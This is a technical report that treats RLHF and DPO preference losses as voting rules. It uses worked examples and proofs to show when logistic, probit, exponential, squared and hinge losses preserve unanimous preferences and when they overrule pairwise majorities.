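# Unanimity and majority reversals under Plackett–Luce, probit, hinge and squared preference losses

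## Preference losses as voting rules

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns scores for items from judgments of the form "a is better than b". Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit language models to what people like. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions, then train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model's scores.

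The people who supply the comparisons often disagree. When a developer trains a single reward model on their pooled answers, the training loss (the function that training minimizes) determines how those disagreements are settled. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) treat the choice of loss as a normative decision as well as a statistical one, because two losses can turn the same votes into different rankings, much as two electoral systems can. The standard choice is the logistic loss, also known as the Bradley–Terry loss. Its main alternatives are Thurstone's probit loss, the squared loss used in IPO, the hinge loss used in SLiC, and the Plackett–Luce loss, which handles rankings of several responses at once. In voting terms, the responses are the candidates, and each person whose preferences enter the data is a voter. A written principle that a developer uses to label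 comparisons can also be a voter.

### From comparisons to rewards

Fix one prompt and a set of possible responses to it. Training gives each response a number, its reward, and the rewards rank the responses. Every recorded "a preferred to b" adds φ(r_a − r_b) to a total, where r_a and r_b are the two rewards and φ is a fixed function of the gap between them. Training looks for the rewards that make the total smallest. A typical φ is large when the gap is negative, meaning that the rewards contradict the voter, and small when the gap is positive. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing. (Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, write the gap the other way round, so an increasing loss in their notation is a decreasing φ.)

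Let w(a,b) be the comparison share, the fraction of voters who prefer a to b. If every pair of responses comes up equally often, the total is proportional to the sum, over all pairs, of

w(a,b) φ(r_a − r_b) + w(b,a) φ(r_b − r_a).

Data of this sort are balanced. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ensure balance by assuming that pairs are sampled uniformly at random and that the data are unlimited. Without balance, a pair that annotators saw ten times as often counts ten times as much, so the result depends partly on whoever chose the questions. Real datasets seldom report w(a,b). Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, note that the vast majority use a single rater or release only aggregated labels.

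Like a ballot, a comparison also carries the same weight however strongly the voter feels. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this point about the logistic loss in DPO, which depends on the direction of a preference but not on its strength.

Most of the literature on pairwise data uses one of five choices of φ. In the table, t is the gap r_a − r_b when a voter prefers a to b, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

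| Loss | φ(t) | at t = −2 | at t = 0 | at t = 2 | Best gap if 3 in 4 prefer a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−t)) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 1.10 |
| Probit | −log Φ(t) | 3.78 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Squared | (t − 1)² | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary reward models and direct preference optimization (DPO) both use the logistic loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO as a way to train the language model on comparisons without reinforcement learning. The probit loss comes from an older model of human judgment by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, and researchers have used it to learn how the stakeholders of a food charity would allocate donations. AdaBoost, a classification algorithm from the 1990s, minimizes the exponential loss, but *Generalized Preference Optimization*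 (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists no preference-training method that does. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss, which comes from support vector machines.

Two of the five losses, probit and logistic, can be derived from a model of human error. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia model a person who perceives the value of each response with some random noise and picks whichever looks better at that moment. The chance of picking a over b is then F(r_a − r_b), where F depends on the noise. The rewards that make the observed choices most likely minimize the sum of −log F(r_a − r_b) over those choices. Normal noise makes F equal to Φ and gives the probit loss. If F is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), this gives the logistic loss. The exponential, squared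 and hinge losses do not come from a noise model of this kind.

The last column of the table covers the case of only two responses. If a share w of voters prefers a, the gap that minimizes the total loss is log(w/(1 − w)) for the logistic loss, half of that for the exponential, Φ⁻¹(w) for the probit and 2w − 1 for the squared. For the hinge it is exactly 1 for any majority short of unanimity. All of these gaps are positive when w exceeds one half, so with two responses every loss in the table ranks the majority's choice first.

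With a third response, the gaps are no longer independent, because r_a − r_c must equal (r_a − r_b) + (r_b − r_c). Training fits three gaps to three shares but can adjust only two of the gaps freely. An and colleagues therefore separate agreement with the majority on an isolated pair from the ranking that results when training minimizes the sum over many pairs. The first is a local property of φ and does not determine the second.

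If every voter prefers a to b, the logistic, probit and exponential losses keep falling as the reward gap between a and b grows, so with two responses no gap is optimal. The squared loss does have an optimal gap, which is 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on the squares of the rewards, which guarantees a unique minimum. Ge and colleagues accept any ranking that can come from rewards arbitrarily close to optimal.

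### DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family

Tang and colleagues observed in Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO) that DPO, IPO and SLiC are the same method with different φ. They treat reward learning as classification, using the reward gap between two responses to predict which one the voter prefers. The natural error measure is the number of wrong predictions, but this is hard to minimize, so they replace it with a convex function φ of the gap. The logistic function gives DPO, the squared function gives IPO and the hinge function gives SLiC.

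RLHF trains a language model (the policy, π) towards high reward, with a penalty of strength β that keeps it near a fixed reference model π_ref, usually the model before preference training. The optimal policy's probability for response a is proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(r_a/β). *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out how to invert this formula, so that r_a equals β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in r_a − r_b. One can therefore replace each reward r_a in the loss with β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) and train the policy directly. Tang and colleagues prove that, for any φ in their family, the policy that minimizes this loss is the one RLHF would produce using the reward that minimizes the original loss.

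According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues proposed IPO because DPO, by dropping the separate reward model, loses a source of regularization and can drift to policies that always give the same answer. Their loss is the squared gap between the difference of two log-ratios and 1/(2τ), where τ sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. With β = 2τ, this is the squared loss in the table, up to a constant factor.

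The hinge loss matches SLiC less closely. *SLiC-HF* (2023), the version for human feedback, applies a hinge with an adjustable margin δ to the log-probabilities of the two responses, with no reference model in the hinge. It adds a cross-entropy term to keep the model near its starting point. Tang and colleagues omit that term and apply the hinge to log-ratios instead. *AMaPO* (2025) describes SLiC both as a ranking loss on likelihoods and as a hinge variation of DPO.

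Tang and colleagues tested several choices of φ, including on a summarization task, and found similar trade-offs between performance and closeness to the reference model once they had tuned β for each. That trade-off is different from how a loss settles disagreement between voters, so the choice of φ may still matter there.

Ordinary RLHF ranks responses by a reward model's output, DPO and IPO rank them by the log-ratio, and SLiC as first published ranks them by the raw log-probability. These quantities can rank the same responses differently. Suppose the reference model gives response a a probability of 1% and response b 10%, and training changes these to 3% and 6%. Response a has the higher log-ratio because its probability tripled while b's fell by 40%, but the model is still twice as likely to produce b.

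Chen and colleagues give the exact relation for DPO when the shares fit the Bradley–Terry model. At the optimum, the ratio π(a)/π(b) equals π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) multiplied by (w/(1 − w))^(1/β), with w = w(a,b). Suppose three voters in four prefer a, and the reference model gives b ten times the probability of a. With β = 1, b is still more probable by ten to three, but β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 3¹⁰, about 59,000, and makes a far more probable. The two DPO-trained models that they tested, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, gave the preferred response the higher probability on only 42% of pairs in one validation set, whereas perfect optimization would have given 99%, at the median over a range of β. The low figures are partly due to length, since longer responses have lower probability, and correcting for it raises them to 54% and 53%. A real training run can therefore stop well short of the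 minimum that results about a loss describe.

For DPO and IPO, "reward" means the log-ratio times β, so a reversal concerns which response training favoured relative to the reference model, not which one the trained model produces more often.

### Unanimity, majorities and Borda scores

Voting theorists judge a rule by axioms, conditions that its outcomes should meet. Unanimity, or Pareto optimality, is the weakest of the usual axioms. It requires that if every voter prefers a to b, the rewards do not put b above a. Ge and colleagues require a to be strictly above b, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues allow a tie. The difference matters for some losses, so this report distinguishes a reversal, where the less preferred response gets a strictly higher reward, from a tie, where both get the same reward.

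Unanimity is defined over voters, so it does not automatically carry over to a set of comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues consider a dataset in which a beat b a hundred times, b beat c once and c beat a once, with no other comparisons. Nobody contradicted any of these preferences, so a ban on reversing uncontradicted preferences would force all three rewards to be equal, although a plainly has a better claim to a high reward than b. They instead require a to rank at least as high as b when a beats b more often than not and also has the better record against every other response.

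Pairwise majority consistency concerns split votes. If the majority preferences on all pairs form one ranking, the rewards must give that ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that the axiom imposes no constraint when the majorities form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. The paper distinguishes this axiom from Condorcet consistency, which requires a response that beats every other one head to head to come first, even when the majorities among the rest don't form a ranking. An and colleagues use the abbreviation PMC for Condorcet consistency, so comparing their results with the others requires some care.

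Unanimity has stronger support than the majority axiom. Every standard voting method satisfies unanimity, according to Ge and colleagues, and a rule that violates it will in some cases give an outcome that all voters would reject. Only some standard methods are consistent with pairwise majorities. Noothigattu and colleagues doubt that the majority axiom is universally desirable and point out that the familiar rules that award points by ballot position all fail it.

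The Borda count is the best-known rule of that class. A response's Borda score is its average comparison share against the other responses, which is the probability that a random voter prefers it to a random rival. With three candidates, giving two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third produces the same ranking. A large majority on one pair can make up for a narrow defeat on another, which pairwise majority consistency forbids.

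The rankings a loss can produce also depend on which rewards are available to it. With free rewards, the tabular case, every response has its own adjustable number, so any ranking is possible. Linear-feature rewards are weighted sums of a response's features, and training adjusts only the weights. If length is the only feature, a positive weight ranks the longest response first and a negative weight ranks the shortest first. No weight puts a response of middle length on top, even if every voter likes it best. Ge and colleagues defend the linear case as a description of practice, where a reward model computes features of a prompt and response and a final layer takes their weighted sum. Language models trained with DPO face a similar limit. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes the log-ratios that a model's weights can produce as a strict subset of all possible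 reward functions.

### Disagreement is not noise

Statisticians have long justified fitting a single reward to many people's votes by treating the votes as noisy readings of one true ranking. As *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) recounts, Condorcet proposed in 1785 that each voter has a fixed probability of ranking any pair correctly. The estimate is then the ranking that makes the observed votes most likely. On this view, a 60–40 split for a over b means that a is slightly better and that people can barely tell. More votes bring the estimate closer to the true ranking.

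The same split can also mean that three people in five firmly prefer a and two firmly prefer b. More votes then give a more precise estimate of the 60–40 split, but not of a true reward, because the voters do not share one. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users, most of whom come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for poorer students. Training on the pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The minority's answers reflect a different need, but the data do not record who those students are, and training averages their answers away as if they were mistakes.

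Noothigattu and colleagues see the same problem in a study that fitted one Bradley–Terry model to online workers' pooled answers about which kidney patients should receive a transplant. The noise model describes a single decision maker with an imprecise sense of value. Applying it to pooled answers requires assuming that one model can represent a whole group, which Noothigattu and colleagues call a "leap of faith". The food-charity study avoided this assumption by fitting a separate probit model to each stakeholder and then combining the models with an explicit Borda vote.

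### The two-ranking profile

A small election shows that the Borda count can violate the majority axiom. A share p of the voters rank A first, B second and C third, and the rest rank B first, C second and A third. With five voters and p = 3/5, three voters hold the first ranking and two hold the second.

A beats both B and C by 3 votes to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. These majority preferences form a single ranking, A, B, C, so pairwise majority consistency requires that ranking. The Borda order, however, is B, A, C. A gets two points from each of three voters, for a total of 6. B gets two points from each of two voters and one from each of the other three, for a total of 7. C gets 2 points in total.

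Each winner has something in its favor. Three voters in five rank A first, so A beats B head to head. But the other two rank A last, while nobody ranks B below second. The ballots do not record how strong these preferences are.

No single reward function with noise around it could have produced these shares. A wins 3/5 of the votes against B and 3/5 against C, so in the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models its reward would exceed both of theirs by the same amount. B and C would then have equal rewards and should split the votes between them evenly, but B wins every vote against C.

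For a general p, A's Borda score is p and B's is 1 − p/2. The majority order is A, B, C when p exceeds 1/2, but A's Borda score exceeds B's only when p exceeds 2/3. A loss's reversal threshold is the share p above which it ranks A strictly first. In this election, the threshold is 1/2 for a loss that always follows the majority order and 2/3 for one that ranks by Borda score.

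## Why decreasing losses do not reverse unanimous preferences

In the two-ranking profile, the voters disagree about A, but all of them prefer B to C. With free rewards and balanced data, no loss φ that decreases everywhere will put C above B. If C had a higher reward than B, swapping their rewards would lower the total loss, so the original rewards could not have minimized it.

### The swap argument

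Let n(x,y) be the number of recorded comparisons in which a voter preferred x to y. The total loss is the sum of n(x,y) φ(r_x − r_y) over all ordered pairs. Response a dominates b if a beats b more often than it loses to b and, against every other response x, a has at least as many wins and at most as many losses as b.

On balanced data, a unanimous preference for a over b always produces domination. Any voter who ranks b above x also ranks a above x, so a has at least as many wins against x as b has. Since a and b are compared with x equally often, a also has no more losses to x than b has.

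Suppose that a dominates b but r_a is lower than r_b by d. The table gives the effect on the total loss when we exchange these two rewards and leave the others unchanged. In the table, r_a and r_b are the rewards before the exchange.

| Comparisons | Change in the total loss |
|---|---|
| Those without a or b | 0 |
| a against b | −[n(a,b) − n(b,a)] · [φ(−d) − φ(d)] |
| Wins of a and b over x | −[n(a,x) − n(b,x)] · [φ(r_a − r_x) − φ(r_b − r_x)] |
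| Losses of a and b to x | −[n(x,b) − n(x,a)] · [φ(r_x − r_b) − φ(r_x − r_a)] |

In each row, the left bracket is zero or positive because a dominates b. The right bracket is zero or positive because φ is decreasing and the first term has the smaller argument. So no row raises the total, and the comparisons of a against b lower it. Intuitively, a win adds less loss when the winner has a high reward, and the exchange gives the higher reward to the response with more wins.

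In the five-voter profile, rewards of 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C give a total logistic loss of 14.6. Swapping the rewards of B and C lowers it to 9.6. B and C each have two wins and three losses against A, so the swap doesn't change the total loss from comparisons with A. The entire reduction comes from the five votes for B over C.

The argument holds whether or not the loss is convex. It also holds with the penalty on squared rewards that Siththaranjan and colleagues add, because exchanging two rewards leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. But it requires that each reward can be set independently. If the rewards are weighted sums of features, there may be no weights that exchange two rewards and keep the rest fixed.

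The logistic, probit and exponential losses all decrease everywhere, so the argument applies to them. The hinge loss is flat once the gap exceeds 1, so the right bracket can be zero in the rows for third responses. The row for a against b still strictly decreases, because φ(−d) = 1 + d is always greater than φ(d). The hinge loss therefore cannot reverse a unanimous preference on balanced data.

The squared loss (t − 1)² increases once the gap t exceeds 1, so the proof fails. The failure comes from comparisons with third responses, since comparisons of a against b still give φ(−d) − φ(d) = 4d > 0. Suppose a's reward is 2 above x's and b's is 3 above x's. A win over x has loss 1 at a's reward and 4 at b's, so raising a to b's reward increases the loss on a's wins over x. When some pairs come up much more often than others, the squared loss can therefore reverse a preference that dominance would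 preserve under the other four losses.

Tang and colleagues require only that φ be decreasing at a gap of zero. The squared loss meets this condition, so belonging to their GPO family does not guarantee unanimity. The swap argument does cover another loss on their list, the truncated squared loss max(0, 1 − t)², which stays at zero beyond a gap of 1.

### Ties under the hinge loss

Exchanging the rewards of a and b changes nothing if they are equal, so ties need a separate argument. Start from a tie and raise r_a slightly while lowering r_b by the same amount. If φ is smooth, the loss on comparisons of a against b falls in proportion to the move. The loss on comparisons with any third response x does not increase to first order, because a and b start from the same gap to x and a has the better record against it. A tie is therefore never optimal for the logistic, probit or exponential loss.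 Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, state the strict version for the logistic loss. If every voter has compared every pair and the rewards can produce any set of differences, then any finite minimum ranks a unanimously preferred response strictly higher.

The hinge loss has a corner at a gap of 1, where this argument fails. Suppose a beat x 21 times and lost 9 times, b beat x 20 times and lost 10 times, and a beat b in their only comparison. The hinge total is smallest when a and b are both exactly 1 above x:

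- Raising a further makes its 9 losses more expensive, at a rate of 9 per unit, and saves only 1 per unit on the comparison with b.
- Lowering b makes its 20 wins more expensive and its 10 losses cheaper, a net cost of 10 per unit, again for a saving of 1.

So a and b tie, although a has a better record against x than b does and has never lost to b. On the same data, the logistic loss places a above x by 0.92 and b above x by 0.63.

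### The theorem for comparison counts

Noothigattu and colleagues prove the result for losses that come from a noise model, where φ = −log F. Their condition for Pareto efficiency is slightly narrower than domination, because a must have strictly more wins and strictly fewer losses than b against every other response. They show in Theorem 3.2 that maximum likelihood estimation, which minimizes such a loss, is Pareto efficient whenever F is strictly increasing, and so −log F is strictly decreasing. Their proof is the swap argument.

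The strict inequalities, taken literally, exclude B and C in the five-voter profile because B and C have identical records against A. The swap still works there, since it needs only one strict inequality. The proof doesn't use the noise model behind F, so it also applies to the exponential loss.

The theorem applies only if the loss has a minimum. For strictly increasing and continuous F, Noothigattu and colleagues show that a finite minimum exists exactly when, for any two responses connected by comparisons, a chain of wins leads from each to the other. The five-voter profile meets this condition even though nobody prefers C to B, because some voters prefer C to A and some prefer A to B. The condition fails if a response never loses, and that response's reward then grows without limit unless training includes a penalty.

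### Shared preferences and recorded preferences

"Unanimous" can mean that every voter would prefer a to b if asked, or that every recorded comparison of the two went to a. The two meanings are equivalent for Ge and colleagues, who assume complete rankings from all voters. In a sparse dataset, a can win every recorded comparison even though some voters who were not asked about the pair would prefer b.

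The recorded reading is too strong. Noothigattu and colleagues give a cycle of 102 comparisons, with 100 for a over b, one for b over c and one for c over a. The recorded reading would require all three rewards to be equal. But no voter with a consistent ranking could hold all three preferences, so at least one of them must lack unanimous support, and the data are too sparse to show which.

Equal rewards would also fit the data badly, with a logistic loss of 70.7. The minimum loss is 5.8, with a at 2.34, c at 0 and b at −2.34. These rewards contradict two single comparisons but fit the hundred. Pareto efficiency as Noothigattu and colleagues define it permits this, because it places no constraint on any pair in this dataset. Even a and b are unconstrained, since b has a win over c and a has none.

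The theorem therefore covers domination in the recorded counts. On balanced data with enough comparisons, this protects preferences that all voters share, which is the purpose Noothigattu and colleagues give for their definition. If every voter values a above b, each voter's answers will show the required pattern with high probability as the number of comparisons grows. If sampling is uneven, the counts may not reflect what voters prefer.

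Four voters and four responses are enough for an example. Two voters rank y, a, b, x. One ranks a, b, x, y and one ranks x, a, b, y. All four prefer a to b. The developer collects 100 comparisons for each of three pairs, spread equally over the voters:

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| a against y | 50 to 50 |
| y against x | 50 to 50 |
| b against x | 75 to 25 |

The logistic loss fits these results perfectly by giving a, x and y the same reward and b a reward higher by log 3, or 1.10. If each voter also compares a with b once, all four choose a, but the minimum still puts b ahead by 0.74. A loss that decreases everywhere has therefore reversed a unanimous preference, even though a won every recorded comparison with b. The theorem doesn't apply because b has 75 recorded wins over x and a has none. If the same voters had compared all six pairs equally often, a and b would have had identical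 records against x and y, and a would have ranked first.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give a formula that explains this. Up to a constant, the logistic loss is an average of the mismatch between the true and fitted shares on each pair, weighted by how often the pair comes up. If some set of rewards matches every share, the weights make no difference. No rewards can do so in the example, because the three common pairs imply that b should beat a 75% of the time, but b never beats a. The weights therefore matter, and the 300 comparisons of the common pairs outweigh the four comparisons of a and b.

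Uneven sampling can be harmless. In the main setting of *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), the two responses in each comparison are independent draws from one distribution, which may favour some responses over others. Responses a and b then meet the same mix of rivals, and a unanimously preferred response keeps its lead under the logistic loss in the limit of many comparisons, however rarely it appears. Correlated pairs can reverse this lead, as when a mostly meets y and b mostly meets x. Correlation also matters for average satisfaction. Gölz and colleagues measure the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and what a method delivers, and show that for RLHF with correlated pairs, this ratio can be arbitrarily large even at a fixed level of noise in the voters' choices.

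Real datasets give some reason to expect correlation. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that crowdworkers at Anthropic choose their own topics and that language models often generate similar answers. They study an objective that weights every pair equally, however many comparisons it has. This would fix the four-voter example only if the developer had also collected some comparisons of a with x and of b with y, so that every pair had a recorded share.

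### Adding a comparison

Noothigattu and colleagues' main result is a monotonicity theorem (Theorem 4.2). If a dataset gains one more comparison in which a beats b, then r_a does not fall relative to any other response, and r_b does not rise relative to any. The theorem requires F to be differentiable and log-concave as well as strictly increasing, which makes φ convex. The logistic and probit losses meet these conditions, so under them a voter's honest answer will not hurt the response they chose.

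With three responses and r_a fixed at zero, an extra win for a over b lowers r_b. Convexity makes the best value of r_c move in the same direction as r_b, so r_c also falls and a gains on both. *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) extends this idea by proving monotonicity for comparisons that also record how strongly a voter prefers one response, with a Gaussian prior on the rewards.

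The squared loss also lacks this property because, as Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) note in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, a further vote for a over b pulls the gap towards 1 even when it is already larger. They also show that the theorem depends on being able to set each response's reward independently. When they trained six Llama models with DPO, a training step sometimes lowered the score of the response that the annotator had chosen. In a language model all responses share the same weights, so a step that widens the gap between two responses can still lower both scores.

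When voters are split, monotonicity can lead to majority reversals. An extra vote for b over c also raises b relative to a, even though that vote doesn't compare a with b. With enough such votes, b can rank above a even when a majority prefers a to b.

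## How logistic, probit and exponential losses overrule majorities

In the five-voter profile, training with the logistic loss on only the comparisons of A and B puts A ahead by log(3/2), or 0.41, which matches A's majority of three to two. Adding the comparisons with C puts B ahead of A by 0.31, even though no voter's preference between A and B has changed and no voter ranks C first.

The order changes because each response has only one reward, which is affected by every comparison involving that response. B won all five comparisons with C, so training widens the gap between them. It could do this by lowering C alone, but two voters prefer C to A, and the loss on their votes grows as C's reward falls. Minimizing the total loss therefore lowers C somewhat and raises B somewhat, which puts B above A. With A's reward set to 0, the minimum has B at 0.305 and C at −1.241. These rewards imply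 the following shares.

| Pair | Voters who prefer the first | Share implied by the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Each implied share is off by 18 points, but the errors cancel for each response. For example, A's implied share is 18 points below its actual vote share against B and 18 points above it against C.

If A and B had to have equal rewards, the total loss over the fifteen comparisons would be at least 8.47. Giving B a higher reward than A adds 0.21 to the loss on the comparisons of A and B but removes 0.29 from the loss on the comparisons with C, so the minimum falls to 8.39. The increase is small because the majority for A over B is narrow.

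### Even and odd parts

How much a preference on one pair can affect another depends on the shape of φ. Any function of the gap splits into an even part, which has the same value at t and −t, and an odd part, which changes sign:

e(t) = [φ(t) + φ(−t)]/2 and o(t) = [φ(t) − φ(−t)]/2.

If t is the gap r_a − r_b, the loss on the pair is then

w(a,b) φ(t) + w(b,a) φ(−t) = e(t) + (2w(a,b) − 1) o(t).

The votes appear only in the factor 2w(a,b) − 1, a's majority margin, which is 0.2 for a 60–40 split and 1 for a unanimous preference. The even part does not depend on the votes, and for a convex φ it is smallest when the gap is zero. It therefore pulls the rewards together, while the odd part pushes them apart in the direction of the majority.

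| Loss | Odd part o(t) | Steepness at t = 0 | at t = 1 | at t = 2 | at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −t/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probit | −½ log(Φ(t)/Φ(−t)) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.21 | 1.64 |
| Exponential | −(e^t − e^(−t))/2 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 3.76 | 10.07 |

The logistic loss has a linear odd part because (1 + e^(−t))/(1 + e^t) equals e^(−t), so that φ(t) − φ(−t) = −t. Linearity makes it possible to add up the votes response by response. On balanced data, the odd parts of all the pairs sum to

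−½ Σ (2w(a,b) − 1)(r_a − r_b),

and in this sum the coefficient of r_a is −½ times the total of a's margins against all its rivals. With m responses, that total is (m − 1)(2B_a − 1), where B_a is a's Borda score. The votes therefore affect the logistic loss only through the Borda scores. Two electorates with the same Borda scores get the same rewards, even if their majorities differ.

Another swap shows that the rewards follow the ranking by Borda score. Suppose a has a higher Borda score than b but a lower reward. Exchanging the two rewards leaves the sum of the even parts unchanged, because balanced data give every pair the same weight. The sum of the odd parts falls by (m − 1)(B_a − B_b)(r_b − r_a), so the original rewards did not minimize the loss. A tie is not optimal either, because raising a's reward slightly and lowering b's by the same amount reduces the sum of the odd parts and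 leaves the sum of the even parts unchanged to first order. If the two Borda scores are equal, strict convexity makes the rewards equal too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues published this result as Theorem 3.1, for free rewards and balanced data, with or without their penalty on squared rewards. Their proof sets the derivative of the loss to zero. Without the penalty, each response's implied wins must then add up to its actual wins, as they do in the five-voter profile. They credit similar earlier results to Rajkumar and Agarwal's *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the underlying identity to Zermelo, and to Bradley and Terry and to Ford, who found it independently. It adds that the voting rule is hard to see in a real reward model because the developer has only a sparse sample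 of comparisons and the model must generalize across prompts and responses.

A small experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrates the theorem. Each response is a number a between 0 and 1. A response below 0.8 is worth a to everyone, while a response of 0.8 or more is worth 2a to half the population and nothing to the other half. The average value is always a, so it is highest at a = 1, but the Borda score is highest just below 0.8, among the responses that nobody finds worthless. The rewards they trained with the logistic loss closely followed the Borda score.

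Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, call losses with a linear odd part "linear-odd losses" and prove that such a loss depends on a dataset's labels only through a single vector. For preference data, that vector lists each response's wins minus its defeats, divided by the number of comparisons. Their list of linear-odd losses includes the logistic and squared losses but not the hinge.

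Without balance, the votes still enter the logistic loss only through net wins. But the even parts give more weight to pairs that come up more often, so exchanging two rewards can change the sum of the even parts. The ranking then need not follow net wins or Borda scores.

### Larger majorities under the probit and exponential losses

The odd parts of the probit and exponential losses get steeper as the gap grows. A vote on a pair with a wide gap therefore has more influence than a vote on a close pair, and Borda scores no longer contain all the relevant information. Both losses also rank B first in the five-voter profile.

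| Loss | B's reward | C's reward | B's lead over A, relative to A's lead if only A and B existed | Reversal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.305 | −1.241 | 0.75 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| Probit | 0.218 | −0.752 | 0.86 | 0.681 |
| Exponential | 0.221 | −0.627 | 1.09 | 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 |

A's reward is 0 throughout. The rewards are on different scales, so the fourth column shows B's lead relative to the lead A would have if the same loss were fitted only to comparisons between A and B.

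The thresholds come from the two-ranking profile, where p is the share of voters who rank A, B, C. As p rises, the only changes are comparisons that A newly wins. Noothigattu and colleagues' monotonicity argument then implies that A's score can only rise relative to B's, so the two tie at a single value of p.

Let s(t) = −φ′(t). This is the push of one comparison: how fast its loss falls as the winner's reward rises relative to the loser's. At the threshold, A and B have the same reward and C is lower by some amount d. The upward and downward pushes on each response must cancel, which gives one equation for B and one for C:

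(2p − 1) s(0) = s(d) and (1 + p) s(d) = (1 − p) s(−d).

In B's equation, B's net losses to A push it down as much as its unanimous wins over C push it up. In C's equation, C's losses to A and B together push it down as much as its wins over A push it up.

For the logistic loss, s(t) = 1/(1 + e^t), so s(0) = 1/2 and C's equation gives s(d) = (1 − p)/2. B's equation then becomes 2p − 1 = 1 − p, so p = 2/3. For the exponential loss, s(t) = e^(−t). B's equation gives e^(−d) = 2p − 1, and C's gives e^(2d) = (1 + p)/(1 − p). Eliminating d leaves (1 + p)(2p − 1)² = 1 − p, which simplifies to p² = 1/2, so p = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. For the probit loss, C's equation gives Φ(d) = (1 + p)/2, and solving B's equation numerically gives p ≈ 0.681.

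Suppose 68 of 100 voters hold the first ranking. A then beats B and C by a majority of 68 to 32, and also has a higher Borda score than B, 0.68 to 0.66. The logistic loss ranks A first, but the probit and exponential losses still rank B first. If 70 voters hold the first ranking, only the exponential loss ranks B first. An and colleagues classify the exponential loss as "Borda-like", which is only approximately true.

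The difference comes from the minority's votes for C over A, which contradict the rewards by the full distance d. The more severely a loss penalizes large errors, the larger the gradient from these votes, and the larger the majority A needs to outweigh the voters who put it last. At the threshold, the gradient from each such vote is 1.67 times that from a vote between A and B under the logistic loss, 1.91 times under the probit and 2.41 times under the exponential. The logistic gradient can never exceed twice its value at a gap of zero. For large errors, the probit gradient grows roughly in proportion to the error, and the exponential gradient grows exponentially.

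This holds for any three responses on balanced data, not only for the two-ranking profile. If A and B tie at a distance d from C, subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A gives

2w(A,B) − 1 = [w(B,C) − w(A,C)] · o′(d)/o′(0).

The left side is A's margin over B. The bracket is how much better B does than A against C. For the logistic loss the last ratio is always 1, so the equation means that A and B have equal Borda scores. For the probit and exponential losses the ratio is greater than 1 unless C is level with A and B. So with three responses and balanced data, these two losses overrule every pairwise majority that the logistic loss overrules, and some larger ones.

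### How common reversals are

Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with uneven counts in which no preference is unanimous. Their Example 5.2 has these results:

- a beats b by 3 to 2.
- a beats c by 3 to 2.
- b beats c by 10 to 1.

The majority order is a, b, c, but the probit and logistic losses both rank b first. With a's score set to 0, the probit loss gives b a score of about 0.217 and c about −0.751, while the logistic loss gives b about 0.316 and c about −1.256.

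They then vary the number of wins for b over c and keep everything else fixed. With slightly more than one win, b's majority over c is as narrow as the others, and the rewards follow the majority order. By the monotonicity theorem, each further win raises b's reward, and b overtakes a at about four wins. For the logistic loss, a and b tie at exactly four.

Their Theorem 5.3 shows that changing the noise model does not solve the problem. Maximum likelihood violates pairwise majority consistency for every noise model whose F is strictly increasing, strictly log-concave and differentiable. The proof starts from data in which b beats c by 100 to 1 and a splits its comparisons with each of them 5 to 5. By symmetry, a's reward lies exactly halfway between the other two, so the order is b, a, c. Now give a slightly more than five wins against each. The majority order becomes a, b, c, but the best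 rewards change continuously with the counts, so a small enough addition leaves b ahead. (Multiplying all the counts by a large number turns the fractional addition into whole votes.)

The same proof covers the exponential loss, which is also decreasing, strictly convex and differentiable.

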